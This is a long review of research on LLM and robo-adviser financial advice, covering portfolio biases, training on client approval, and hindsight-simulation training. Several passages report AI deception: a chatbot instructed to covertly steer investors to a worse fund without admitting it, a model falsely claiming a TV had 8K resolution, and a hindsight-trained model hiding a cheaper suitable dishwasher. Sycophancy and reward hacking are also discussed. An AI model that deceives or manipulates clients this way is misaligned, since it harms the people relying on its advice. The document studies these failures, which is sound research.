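The broadest test of AI portfolios had fairly reassuring results. For *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025) asked 32 models to advise 64 invented investors, who differed in home country, attitude to risk, gender, experience and interest in sustainability. The models generally gave suitable advice, and their portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. The researchers found signs of home bias but none of gender discrimination. Fieberg and Hornuf had also found home bias in an earlier test of GPT-4, whose portfolios changed little with how long the client planned to invest.

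*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) made the questions more realistic by asking a representative sample of adults to write their own. The researchers put these questions to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, then simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice for life. According to Kapadia and colleagues, the advice broadly followed established financial principles but was less reliable on subtler points that depend on a household's situation.

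Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) were more critical in *Biased echoes*. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 270 times how to invest $10,000, varying the investor's age and willingness to take risks, and compared the answers with a fund of shares from around the world.

| | Chatbots' portfolios | Global share fund |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of American shares | over 93% | 59% |
| Weight of the three most heavily traded shares | up to 28% | 9% |
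| Weight of single shares and actively managed funds | over 51% | 0% |

The chatbots also recommended funds with higher fees. The researchers found similar biases in two newer models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both are now well out of date.

The first row is weak evidence of home bias. The request was in English and dollars and didn't mention a country, so a chatbot could reasonably have assumed the client was American. It might also have favoured American companies wherever the client lived. Fieberg and colleagues have better evidence because they varied the client's country. Winder and colleagues call the second row trend chasing, but it measures how heavily people had traded a share, not how much its price had risen. Some of the result may reflect a preference for large, famous companies.

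Over the next 18 months, the ChatGPT and Gemini portfolios did about as well as the global fund after adjustment for volatility, while Copilot's did worse. This is weak evidence of the quality of the advice, because the chatbots had recommended a lot of technology shares, which did well in that period.

*AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected daily share recommendations from several models and found that they also favoured popular companies. The portfolios were undiversified and leaned towards large companies, shares that had recently risen, and companies whose market price was high relative to the value on their books. The models chose mainly by how much media attention a company received. Their picks did not earn significantly more than comparable shares, so a client who followed them would have taken avoidable risk without reliably higher returns.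 However, the models were asked for shares, and the same models might have recommended a fund to a client who asked what to do with their savings.

There is less evidence on the disposition effect, and it comes from models that trade for themselves. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had agents based on 14 leading models trade a share with one another in a simulated market. The agents were more inclined to sell after a gain than after a loss. They also relied too heavily on recent returns when forecasting prices, a habit that leads people to buy shares that have already risen.

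The first finding is hard to interpret because even a rational trader could show a disposition effect in this market. The share paid an average of 0.7 units each period and cash earned 5%, so the share was always worth 0.7/0.05, or 14 units, and the agents had the information to work this out. An agent that had bought at 12 would be right to sell at 17, and one that had bought at 17 would be right to hold at 12. In similar experiments with older models, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that prices usually stayed near the share's true value and that the agents behaved more rationally than people do.

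### Where the biases could come from

A language model could favor famous companies because of the text it first learned from, later training on people's approval, the wording of the question or the client's own wishes. Only a preference caused by training on approval would be evidence that approval makes advice worse.

The initial text is an obvious suspect because journalists and investors write far more about some companies than others. Winder and colleagues blame the training data, though they did not test it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tried to measure the preferences that models already hold. They gave six models equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large American companies, with every argument predicting a 5% price move. With the evidence balanced, a consistent decision would have to reflect the model's own view. They asked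 about each company ten times and calculated

strength of preference = |times it chose to buy − times it chose to sell| / 10

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 on average for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. GPT-4.1's scores were nearly equal, at 0.43 and 0.40. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to a "popularity effect", in which models form firmer views of companies that appear more often in their training data. That is plausible, but a model would score 1 whether it always chose to buy or always chose to sell. These scores alone therefore don't show that models favor buying shares in large companies.

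Most of the six models also favored arguments for betting against recent price trends, which seems to contradict the trend chasing in the other studies. The difference may come from the task, since a model given both sides of an argument can reason about them, while one asked to name some good shares may list those that appear most often in its training text.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces language models' cognitive biases mainly to their initial training, with later training modifying them. It compared the patterns of bias in models that shared their initial training with those in models that shared later training examples, and checked how much the patterns varied by chance. An earlier paper, *Instructed to Bias* (2023), had not settled where the biases begin but suggested that examples and human feedback used in later training might contribute. Neither paper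 is about investment advice.

The client's stated wishes have a large effect on the advice language models give. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, created 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other details varied almost independently. They asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to build each client a portfolio from the same 20 products, then fitted a statistical model to find which details best predicted the portfolios. For most of the GPT models, the client's own description of their risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered.

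Ross and Lo measure how concentrated the weight is by squaring each detail's share and adding up the squares. The result is 1 if a single detail decides everything, and close to 0 if many details count equally. For GPT-4o's allocation to shares it was 0.78, about what you would get if one detail had 88% of the weight. The GPT-5.4 models spread the weight more evenly, and the largest of them also gave noticeable weight to age and how long the client planned to invest. Letting the models search the web made portfolios more diversified, but in the GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

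A client who feels bold after a good year in the market could therefore get such an adviser to recommend too many shares just by ticking "aggressive". This can happen without any training on approval, since the adviser is doing what the client asked. Following the client's answer may even be right if they understand the risk, but a good adviser would check it against their income and when they will need the money.

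Prompts can also weaken a bias. When Winder and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid common mistakes such as poor diversification and active management, the weight of American shares fell to about 80%, and the weight of heavily traded shares no longer differed significantly from the global fund's. When they asked it only to avoid management fees, it still put over 48% in single shares and active funds. Ouyang and Sui could make price bubbles in their market smaller or larger by telling the agents to suppress or follow particular habits.

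These results are useful to developers, but they don't show where a habit came from, because an instruction might suppress a habit learned from financial journalism just as well as one learned from ratings.

### The same model before and after training

The best way to isolate the effect of later training is to compare the same model before and after it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) did this in *How Ethical Should AI Be?* with Mistral 7B, a small model that had received little such training. They trained copies of it on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour, then gave the models investment tasks. The original usually described itself as risk-neutral. The copy trained on all three qualities described itself as risk-averse in 98% of its answers and invested less. It also put less into an American index fund and more into government bonds, and it remained cautious even when told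 to enjoy risk.

Training that is not about money can therefore change how a model invests, and here it made the model more cautious. That might help explain why the AI systems in the fraud study endorsed legitimate funds less often than people did, although they were different models with different training. But Ouyang and colleagues trained on examples of ethical behaviour. Training on investors' ratings could have the opposite effect if investors rewarded exciting forecasts.

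*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) came closer to testing whether a model can inherit investors' preferences. It first compared the original and instruction-trained versions of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All four had average risk tolerance on a standard questionnaire, but the trained versions were more consistent. A simple formula predicted 94% of the trained Llama's choices between gambles, compared with 70% of the original's. The training of these versions can combine several methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human preferences.

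In their main experiment, they used direct preference optimisation to train models on the choices of simulated investors. One of these investors followed prospect theory, the account of loss aversion that economists have used to explain the disposition effect. Relative to a reference point of $500, this investor valued outcomes as

value of a gain of x = x^0.88

value of a loss of x = −2.25 × x^0.88

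With these numbers, a coin flip that could lose $100 is acceptable only if it could also win at least $251. The simulated investor usually chose the option with the higher average value, with some random variation.

After training, six models made the same choice as this investor in 85% to 93% of new cases. Because of the random variation, even applying the exact formula would have matched only 95% of the choices. With four options instead of two, agreement was 71% to 79%, compared with a ceiling of 84%. Showing the models up to 40 of the investor's choices in the prompt, without training, did not work.

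A model trained on a risk-seeking investor's choices in the gambles also became more willing to take financial risks on a separate questionnaire, while its answers about health, ethics and recreation changed less. This suggests that training a model on clients' ratings of some financial answers could affect its advice on other financial questions.

Wang and colleagues consider this a benefit, because it could help an adviser match a client's real attitude to risk. But training on a client's choices would copy their mistakes as closely as their real preferences. The experiment shows that preference training can pass on loss aversion, but the investors were simulated with formulas, the choices were between gambles, and nobody rated any advice.

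No published study seems to have trained an AI adviser on clients' ratings and then measured whether it repeats investors' mistakes. The portfolio tests compare finished models, and developers disclose too little about the training for these tests to separate the effect of training for approval from the effect of everything else the models learned.

A simple experiment could test whether training on clients' approval teaches a model to endorse investors' mistakes. Researchers could collect answers to real financial questions and have both clients and independent experts compare them. They could then train one copy of a model on the clients' choices and another on the experts', leave a third without this training, and ask all three about losing shares, last year's best fund and large stakes in one company. If the copy trained on clients' choices endorsed more mistakes than the third copy,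 that would be direct evidence that training on approval had this effect. The copy trained on experts' choices would show whether any preference training did the same. Repeating the training with several values of beta would show how quickly the problem grows.

A project at MIT will test whether flattery leads people to make worse economic decisions. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, explains that the researchers distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer towards what the user believes, from verbal sycophancy, which affects only the tone. They plan to vary both and measure the quality of people's decisions. This could show whether an adviser can be warm to a client with a losing share without giving worse advice, but the project has not yet reported results.

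## What automated advice did to investors' portfolios

Economists have tracked what investors did after using robo-advisers, which follow fixed rules. A study published in November 2026 appears to be the first to link conversations with an AI assistant to later trades. With both kinds of advice, the investors who had been badly diversified gained the most. But in an August 2026 experiment, a chatbot steered most people into the worse of two funds when researchers told it to.

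Robo-advisers show how advice can affect portfolios when clients' approval doesn't shape it. A robo-adviser will propose selling a losing share even if the client doesn't want to hear it. Clients can still refuse or stop using the service, so their approval affects who benefits.

### A portfolio optimiser in India

In July 2015, an Indian brokerage gave its clients a free tool for improving their share portfolios. The tool loaded the shares a client already owned and could add up to 15 others that traded heavily. It then calculated the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio, meaning the best expected return for its volatility. The client could then place all the trades with one click.

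D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, found that the tool helped some clients much more than others. The figures here come from their 2018 working paper and may differ slightly from the published ones. Clients who held only one or two stocks before using the tool roughly doubled that number on average. Their portfolios became much less volatile, and their returns improved relative to the market. Clients who held more than ten stocks slightly reduced that number, and their returns barely changed, but they traded more and paid more in fees. Across all users, monthly trading fees rose by about 15%, which benefited the brokerage.

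These results come from comparing the same clients before and after they first used the tool, but a client who had already decided to reorganise their savings might have diversified without it. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore looked at days when the brokerage had its human advisers phone clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients whom an adviser tried to reach on the same day but couldn't. The two groups should be similar, because whether someone picks up the phone is largely luck.

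The two groups are not perfectly matched, because the first leaves out people who answered but didn't want to try the tool. In this comparison, clients with few shares still bought more of them, but the fall in volatility disappeared. The evidence that the tool got clients to own more shares is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made their portfolios safer.

The tool also weakened the disposition effect. Before using it, clients sold a larger fraction of their winners than of their losers, by about 2 percentage points. Afterwards the gap was about 1.4 points, or 30% smaller. The phone-call comparison also showed a reduction. Clients had shown little sign of buying shares that had just gone up, and this changed only slightly.

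Some of the improvement may be mechanical. The optimiser doesn't use the price the client paid for a share, so a client who accepts its trades will sell some losing shares even if their own habits haven't changed. The median user tried the tool only once, which gave them little chance to learn from it.

An adviser that follows fixed rules can also chase returns, even if no client has ever rewarded it for doing so. The optimiser used only three years of past prices, and D'Acunto and colleagues think it probably favoured shares that had risen a lot in that time.

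### Who took the advice and who ignored it

The Indian clients who tried the optimiser had more money with the brokerage than other clients and chose somewhat better shares, so they were not the ones who most obviously needed help. They also traded much more, averaging 186 trades over the study period compared with 122. Even among users who had held only one or two shares, just 38% owned more a month later. The average number held in that group doubled because some of them bought many more.

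Clients also ignored much of the advice from a robo-adviser in an employee savings plan. Brière, Huynh and Niall, who work for the asset manager Amundi, describe this robo-adviser in a review of AI tools for investors. It asks employees about their experience, their attitude to risk and when they will need the money, then recommends a mix of the funds their employer offers. If an employee accepts, the robo-adviser makes the changes and later emails them whenever their portfolio drifts too far from the recommended mix.

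An alert made these employees 29% more likely to rebalance, compared with a usual rate of 10%. That means either 13% or 39% of those who got an alert rebalanced, depending on whether the 29% is a relative increase or percentage points. Either way, most did not rebalance, which cost them little because automatic rebalancing would have earned only slightly more.

Brière and colleagues also report that after signing up, employees raised their equity share, which had averaged 22%, by 3% (presumably percentage points), and that their risk-adjusted returns improved by about 2% a year after fees. The shift into equities can't explain much of the improvement. If equities earn 6 points more than safe savings, as in the earlier examples, holding 3 points more of them adds less than 0.2 points a year. Better funds and regular rebalancing may have contributed, but people who sign up for a robo-adviser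 may also have decided to take more care of their savings. Amundi has a commercial interest in such services too.

In the German brokerage experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, only about 5% of customers accepted free, unbiased advice, which remains the most extreme case of clients turning advice down. These refusals give developers a legitimate reason to care about approval. Suppose a blunt adviser reduces return loss by 1 percentage point a year for clients who follow it, but only 20% do. A more tactful one reduces it by 0.5 points, and 60% follow it. Averaged over everyone offered the service, the blunt adviser reduces return loss by 0.2 points a year and the tactful one by 0.3.

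A developer who cared only about clients' welfare would therefore choose the more popular adviser here. But a third adviser that kept 90% of clients by agreeing with everything they said would get the best ratings and save them nothing. The average benefit depends on how many clients follow the advice and how much it helps those clients, and approval mainly indicates how many follow it.

### What investors bought after using an AI assistant

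Unlike these robo-advisers, a chatbot can discuss the client's reasons and may have been trained partly on approval. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied investors on Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' subsequent trades.

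Baldinger considered three possible outcomes. The assistant might teach investors to diversify, or it might encourage more share picking by making individual companies easier to research. It might also change nothing, if it was sycophantic and endorsed what investors already planned to do.

Investors diversified more after they started using the assistant. The proportion of their purchases that went into index funds rather than individual shares rose by 7.6 percentage points. In *Your Portfolio on AI*, Gupta (2026) puts this rise at about 23% of the earlier level, which implies that index funds had made up about a third of purchases. Gupta supervised Baldinger's work, so the post is not an independent assessment. The funds and shares that investors bought also had lower fees, and their company-specific volatility fell by 11% to 14%.

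Baldinger estimated the effect with a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on people starting to use the assistant at different times. Suppose one investor starts in March and another in September. Between winter and summer, the first investor's index-fund share rises from 30% to 42%, while the second's rises from 35% to 39%. The second investor hasn't used the assistant yet, so that 4-point rise must have some other cause, such as market news. If it affected both investors equally, the assistant accounts for the remaining 8 points of the first investor's 12-point rise.

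The method fails if investors who were about to adopt the assistant were already moving towards index funds. Gupta reports no sign of this in the months before adoption. The shift appeared in the month they started using the assistant and was still present nine months later. However, someone who suddenly decided to sort out their finances could try the assistant and buy an index fund in the same month, and data from earlier months wouldn't show this.

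### How much diversification was worth

Return loss, the yearly cost of poor diversification, fell by 0.43 percentage points on average and by 1.01 points for investors with less diversified portfolios. Gupta compares the average drop to the gap between investors with low and high numeracy.

The client with $6,000 in one company's shares and $9,000 in a savings account has a return loss of 2.1 points. Moving $2,000 from the shares to a global index fund would cut that loss to about 1.1 points, assuming that the shares rise and fall with the market on average and that the rest of their movement comes from the company's own fortunes. This is almost exactly the improvement Baldinger found for less diversified investors, and it would be worth about $150 a year to this client. The expected return would stay the same, while the portfolio's typical yearly swing would fall from 12 points to 9.3.

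A lower return loss doesn't always mean the client is better off. Selling half the shares and putting the money in the savings account would reduce it by about the same amount, but would also halve the portfolio's expected return above the savings rate. Better diversification more likely explains most of the gain, because Baldinger found a shift from individual shares to index funds. Return loss also leaves out anything investors pay to use the platform.

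The investors Baldinger studied may be easier to help than most people because they had joined a wealth-management platform, linked their accounts to it and chosen to try the assistant. Someone who trades for fun might never do this, or might use the assistant to find more shares to trade. All the data come from one company, where Baldinger was an unpaid contractor with no financial interest in the business.

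### A temporary change to the assistant's instructions

In December 2025, Mezzi rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each question. The new version encouraged the assistant to recommend specific funds or shares by their ticker codes. Mezzi reversed the change in January 2026.

| | Before | New instructions | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers recommending that the investor buy a specific ticker | 18% | 33% | 6% |
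| Funds' share of purchases | | rose 8 points | fell 8 points |

This is better evidence that the advice caused the purchases, because Mezzi chose when to change the instructions. An investor's decision to get organised could explain why they started using the assistant, but it can't easily explain why purchases rose and fell as the prompt changed. But both changes came near the end of the year, when many Americans adjust their investments for tax reasons, and this could account for part of the movement.

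Purchases did not change in proportion to recommendations. Specific recommendations rose by 15 percentage points and later fell by 27, but the share of purchases going into funds changed by about 8 points each time. Perhaps investors who had already heard the case for index funds kept buying some after the assistant stopped naming such funds.

Gupta describes the new instructions as encouraging specific tickers, but not funds in particular. The models' own tendencies seem to explain why so many of the recommendations were for funds. Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their questions, yet the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. When investors didn't mention a particular share, about 90% of its buy recommendations were for funds.

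This seems to conflict with *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, in which language models recommended undiversified portfolios of popular companies. But the researchers in that study asked the models for shares, while Mezzi's investors often asked broader questions and the assistant could see what they owned.

Within ten trading days, investors acted on 36% of the answers that recommended buying something. Some had probably planned to buy anyway, so the assistant probably didn't prompt all of these purchases. Investors were more likely to follow answers that discussed their portfolios in detail, while other personal information made no detectable difference. Gupta suggests that this may be why earlier, generic advice from finance professors had so little effect. However, investors who ask detailed questions about their holdings may already be more inclined to act.

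For a developer, this complicates the findings on personalisation. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a short description of the user made models more likely to agree when they should not have. On Mezzi, information about a client's portfolio seems to have made sound advice more convincing. Both can be true because the same facts can help an adviser explain why a large stake in one company is risky or find reasons to praise that stake.

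Baldinger's results are evidence against the strongest worry about training on approval, which is that it makes models endorse whatever investors already do. Both OpenAI and Google train models on human feedback, yet the assistant often recommended index funds to people who hadn't asked about them. But suggesting an index fund for new money is easier than telling someone to sell a stock they have defended for years. Neither the index-fund share nor the return loss shows how the assistant handled that harder conversation.

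### A chatbot told to promote the worse fund

Mezzi's investors benefited because the assistant recommended sensible funds. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), University of Bayreuth economists Greubel, Guhling and Herweg tested what happens when a chatbot recommends a bad fund. They ran an online experiment with 3,700 people, of whom 2,300 played investors and the rest played banks or financial advisers.

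Each investor first decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the fund at the end. Provider B charged 6 units for each purchase and took 3% at the end. For either provider,

final value = (amount invested each period − purchase charge) × (1 − final fee) × growth factor

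The growth factor depends only on the index, so it is the same for both providers and can't affect which one is better.

| Amount invested each period | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 | 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 |

In every possible market, A is better for someone investing 50 units and B is better for someone investing 100. The two are equal at about 66.7 units. The right choice doesn't depend on an investor's attitude to risk, which makes this one of the few studies of financial advice with an indisputably right answer for each person.

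The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. When the researchers simply asked it for the better provider in a separate test, it was right 99% of the time. In the experiment, they randomly assigned it a provider to promote, without the investors' knowledge. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), the researchers told it to steer the investor subtly towards that provider and never admit to favouring it.

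Some investors instead heard that the chatbot belonged to their bank, and that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. Others chatted with a human adviser, either another participant or someone who reported working as a financial adviser. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they promoted.

| Source of advice | Correct choices when it promoted the better fund | Correct choices when it promoted the worse fund |
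|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, with the bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose correctly. The chatbot raised that share by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. It was clearly more persuasive than the lay advisers. Its advantage over the professionals was smaller, and it was less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional.

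Without advice, 88% of investors chose correctly when B was the better provider, but only 28% did when A was better. This suggests that many used a rule of thumb, possibly picking the provider with the lower percentage fee, which was always B. The chatbot was most useful to investors for whom this rule failed, and between 74% and 86% of them chose correctly when it promoted A. Among investors for whom the rule worked, promoting the wrong provider reduced correct choices from 88% to about 48%. This second group had more financial knowledge on average, but it gave them limited protection.

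### Why disclosure may have failed

Investors learned from the disclosure that the bank could earn a bonus, but not how large it was or which choice would trigger it. A client who knows only that an adviser has a financial interest can't tell which way to correct for it. A statement such as "we earn more if you choose provider A" might have had more effect.

Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which chatbots led people to choose more sponsored products. Telling people explicitly that products were sponsored didn't significantly reduce the effect, which makes it less likely that vagueness was the only problem.

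The low stakes may matter more. If the index grows at its average rate, an investor who picks the worse provider loses up to about 9 pence, depending on how much they invest, and about 6 pence if they invest the full 100 units. People may check advice more carefully when choosing a pension, and they can ask for a second opinion. Participants were also comparing invented providers they had no reason to like or distrust. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can change people's choices between unfamiliar providers, but the 30-point fall is a poor guide to what would happen with someone's life savings.

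Most investors sent a single message, whether their adviser was a chatbot or a human, so the chatbot's greater success didn't come from talking more often. Both kinds of adviser mostly made arguments about fees. Greubel and colleagues then had a language model rate the persuasiveness of each conversation from 1 to 9 without telling it whether the adviser was human. The chatbot averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Adjusting for this score reduced the gap in success from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, but the gap was 6.3 points when the analysis also adjusted for language style. Better arguments probably explain part of the chatbot's advantage, though people may also trust advice more when they know it comes from an AI.

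### How investors rated the good and bad advice

Greubel and colleagues also asked investors how satisfied they were with the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5. The chatbot without a bank label averaged 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The bank's chatbot averaged 3.98 and 3.76.

This result is encouraging for training advisers on approval, because it shows that lay ratings can contain some information about the quality of financial advice. In the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, by contrast, people were more willing to use the cheerful adviser that seemed to help them less. Those two advisers had different personalities, whereas the Bayreuth study used the same model for both kinds of advice and changed mainly the recommendation, so style was less likely to outweigh substance. The Bayreuth investors could also check the advice with a calculator,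 which people can rarely do when deciding whether to sell a losing share.

But bad advice still got a fairly good rating, even though about two thirds of the people who received it chose the worse fund. The lower average may come entirely from the people who weren't misled. If the misled investors gave the chatbot 4.08, the same as the average for good advice, the remaining third would only have to give it about 3.1 to bring the overall average down to 3.75. In that case, the chatbot would get lower ratings for failing to persuade people, and training on those ratings could produce a more convincing chatbot that still recommended the worse fund.

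Greubel and colleagues don't report ratings separately for people who followed the bad advice and people who rejected it. That comparison would show whether misled clients give any sign that something is wrong. Greubel and colleagues suggest a more modest use for ratings, which is to review the advice when satisfaction is unusually low. This could catch clumsy attempts to mislead clients but would probably miss the most successful ones.

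### Who decides what the adviser recommends

People followed the chatbot's advice in both studies, whether it was good or bad for them. Whether they benefited depended on what the chatbot recommended, which depended on its training and the instructions its company wrote. On Mezzi, changing the system prompt for about a month shifted what investors bought. A less scrupulous platform could use the same method to promote a fund that pays it a commission.

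Tim de Silva, who worked on the tests of AI advice with questions written by ordinary people, told Stanford GSB in an interview that general assistants often recommended Vanguard or Fidelity index funds without being asked. He considers these recommendations reasonable, but points out that developers know many people use their models for financial advice and may also have an incentive to get them to buy certain products.

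The recommendations are already very concentrated. According to Gupta, 54% of those on Mezzi were for VTI, a Vanguard fund that covers the whole American share market. Gupta suspects that the models picked this up from Reddit's many Vanguard enthusiasts. VTI is cheap and holds shares in thousands of companies, so it is an improvement for someone with most of their money in one share. But a client who buys only VTI may still have too much money in one country. If millions of people got the same advice, even a small flaw in it could be costly.

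Clients can also influence the advice they get. Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) found in *The double-edged mind* that access to chatbots can encourage people to invest in the stock market, which would help savers who keep everything in cash. But it also let people confirm and strengthen beliefs that the researchers had induced in them. Even an unbiased chatbot could have this effect, because people could prompt it to support what they wanted to believe.

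The Bayreuth chatbot promoted a provider chosen at random, so the investor's existing preference sometimes worked against its persuasion. An adviser trained to please would use its persuasive skill to support whatever the client already believed, and the client would have less reason to doubt the advice. Training on approval could do the most damage in this way, but no study has yet measured how much money investors would lose.

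## Collecting feedback after the outcome instead of before it

A developer could make clients' ratings more informative by asking for them after clients have seen the results of the advice. But waiting takes years, and it would be wrong to let a model give people bad advice so that it can learn from their losses. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes simulating the consequences and showing them to raters before they rate the advice. This worked well in a shopping task. Investing is harder, because a shopper can check at once whether a television has the promised resolution, while a profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether investment advice was good.

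### How hindsight simulation works

The method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A customer, either a real person or a language model playing one, talks to the AI adviser and then makes a decision, such as which of three televisions to buy. Another model, the simulator, generates what happens next, such as whether the television meets the customer's needs. The customer rates the adviser only after this simulated outcome. The rest of the training is the same as before, using either a reward model or direct preference optimisation.

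Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Foresight value is the benefit the customer expects when the conversation ends, and hindsight value is the benefit the simulator predicts from the customer's decision. In simplified form,

foresight value = sum of (customer's probability for each outcome × benefit of that outcome)

hindsight value = sum of (simulator's probability for each outcome × benefit of that outcome)

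An adviser can raise foresight value either by helping the customer decide well or by making the customer too optimistic, but it can raise hindsight value only by changing what the customer does.

The two funds in the earlier example are expected to earn 5.8% and 5% after fees. If an adviser convinces a client that the second fund will earn 12%, that recommendation has a foresight value of 12, compared with 5.8 for an honest recommendation of the first. With hindsight simulation, the client buys the second fund and then sees simulated returns that average 5%. The exaggeration now lowers the adviser's score by 0.8 instead of raising it by 6.2.

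This works only if the simulator isn't given the conversation. A language model whose prompt includes the adviser's claim that a fund will earn 12% might simulate a return close to 12%, and the adviser would again be rewarded for exaggerating. Liang and colleagues therefore leave the conversation out of the prompt, so the simulator's errors can't depend on what the adviser said.

The simulator can still be wrong. If it overestimates every fund's return by 3 points, the two funds score 8.8 and 8, and the better one still scores higher. But if it overestimates only last year's most successful funds, and the second fund is one of them, the scores are 5.8 and 8. Training then rewards the adviser for recommending the worse fund, though not for lying to the client. This could easily happen, since some language models already favour shares that have recently risen.

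### Results from a shopping task

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the adviser had information on the price and eight features of each of three products, and the customer had to ask for it. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution.

True utility measures how well the customer did. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77. In one conversation with these prices, a model trained on immediate feedback recommended a third television for $1,010 and told the customer that it also had 8K resolution, although the product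 information didn't specify its resolution.

A larger Llama model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and supplied the feedback for training. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on immediate feedback with a reward model, its satisfaction ratings reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when Llama 2 7B simulated the outcomes itself, so the method can work with a fairly inaccurate simulator, at least for shopping.

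Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B on 200 people recruited online. Each participant asked one version about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate was the share of buyers who returned it.

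| | Standard training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were so close that the difference could easily have been due to chance. A developer who looked only at these ratings would have had no reason to choose the version that served people far better.

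Among people who used the hindsight-trained version, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher true utility. There was no significant relationship among people who used the other version. Immediate approval may therefore be a reasonable guide to quality when an adviser is honest, but may stop being useful when training rewards the adviser for inflating that approval.

The participants only tested the finished models, and no human ratings went into training. Liang and colleagues checked their AI judge on ten shopping scenarios, and in all ten it chose the same shop as most of the human participants. That is reassuring for shopping, but people and models may agree less about investments.

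### What the customer never finds out

Hindsight training also taught a model to withhold information. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three products had them, at $950 and $770, but the model said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, because it met the requirement and the simulated outcome covered only that product. Liang and colleagues also tried giving the customer full information, which brought satisfaction and true utility closer together.

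Hidden fund fees can go unnoticed by clients in the same way, and missed opportunities can be even harder to spot. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating, so they had no new reason to give a lower rating to an adviser who had discouraged them from buying a good product. Similar ratings in finance could favour an adviser who frightens a nervous saver into keeping everything in cash.

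Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being, with rewards for results such as reduced regret. But an adviser can reduce a client's regret either by helping them choose well or by never mentioning what the alternatives earned, so regret is a safe target only if the client sees a fair comparison with those alternatives.

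### Why investment returns are a poor training signal

Shoppers learn whether a television has 8K resolution straight away, but savings may have to last for decades. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how far a shortened view can mislead raters. If they see the results for N years ahead, the error in comparing two advisers can be at most

γ^(N+1) × (best possible yearly benefit − worst possible yearly benefit) / (1 − γ)

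where γ is the value of a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. If γ is 0.97, seeing one year ahead still leaves 94% of the error that would be possible with no view of the results at all. Seeing 30 years ahead leaves 39%. A simulator can produce 30 years of results in seconds, though any mistake in its assumptions has longer to build up.

Real returns also contain a lot of luck. Suppose an AI adviser raises a client's expected return by 1 percentage point a year, and the client's yearly return typically strays from its average by 15 points. Over n years, the average return has a standard error of 15/√n. To be significant at the 5% level, the advantage must be at least 1.96 times the standard error, so

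n = (1.96 × 15 / 1)² ≈ 860 years

Even after 860 years, the advantage would go undetected about half the time because of bad luck. An 80% chance of detecting it would take nearly 1,800 years. For an advantage of 0.43 points, the drop in return loss on Mezzi, the formula that gave 860 years gives about 4,700. Checking the portfolio every month wouldn't help, because twelve monthly returns contain no more evidence about the yearly average than the single annual return.

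A company with 4,700 clients gets less than 4,700 years' worth of independent evidence in one year, because most portfolios rise and fall with the same market. If any two clients' returns have a correlation of 0.5, even a million clients in a single year provide only about as much information about the average return as two clients with independent returns would.

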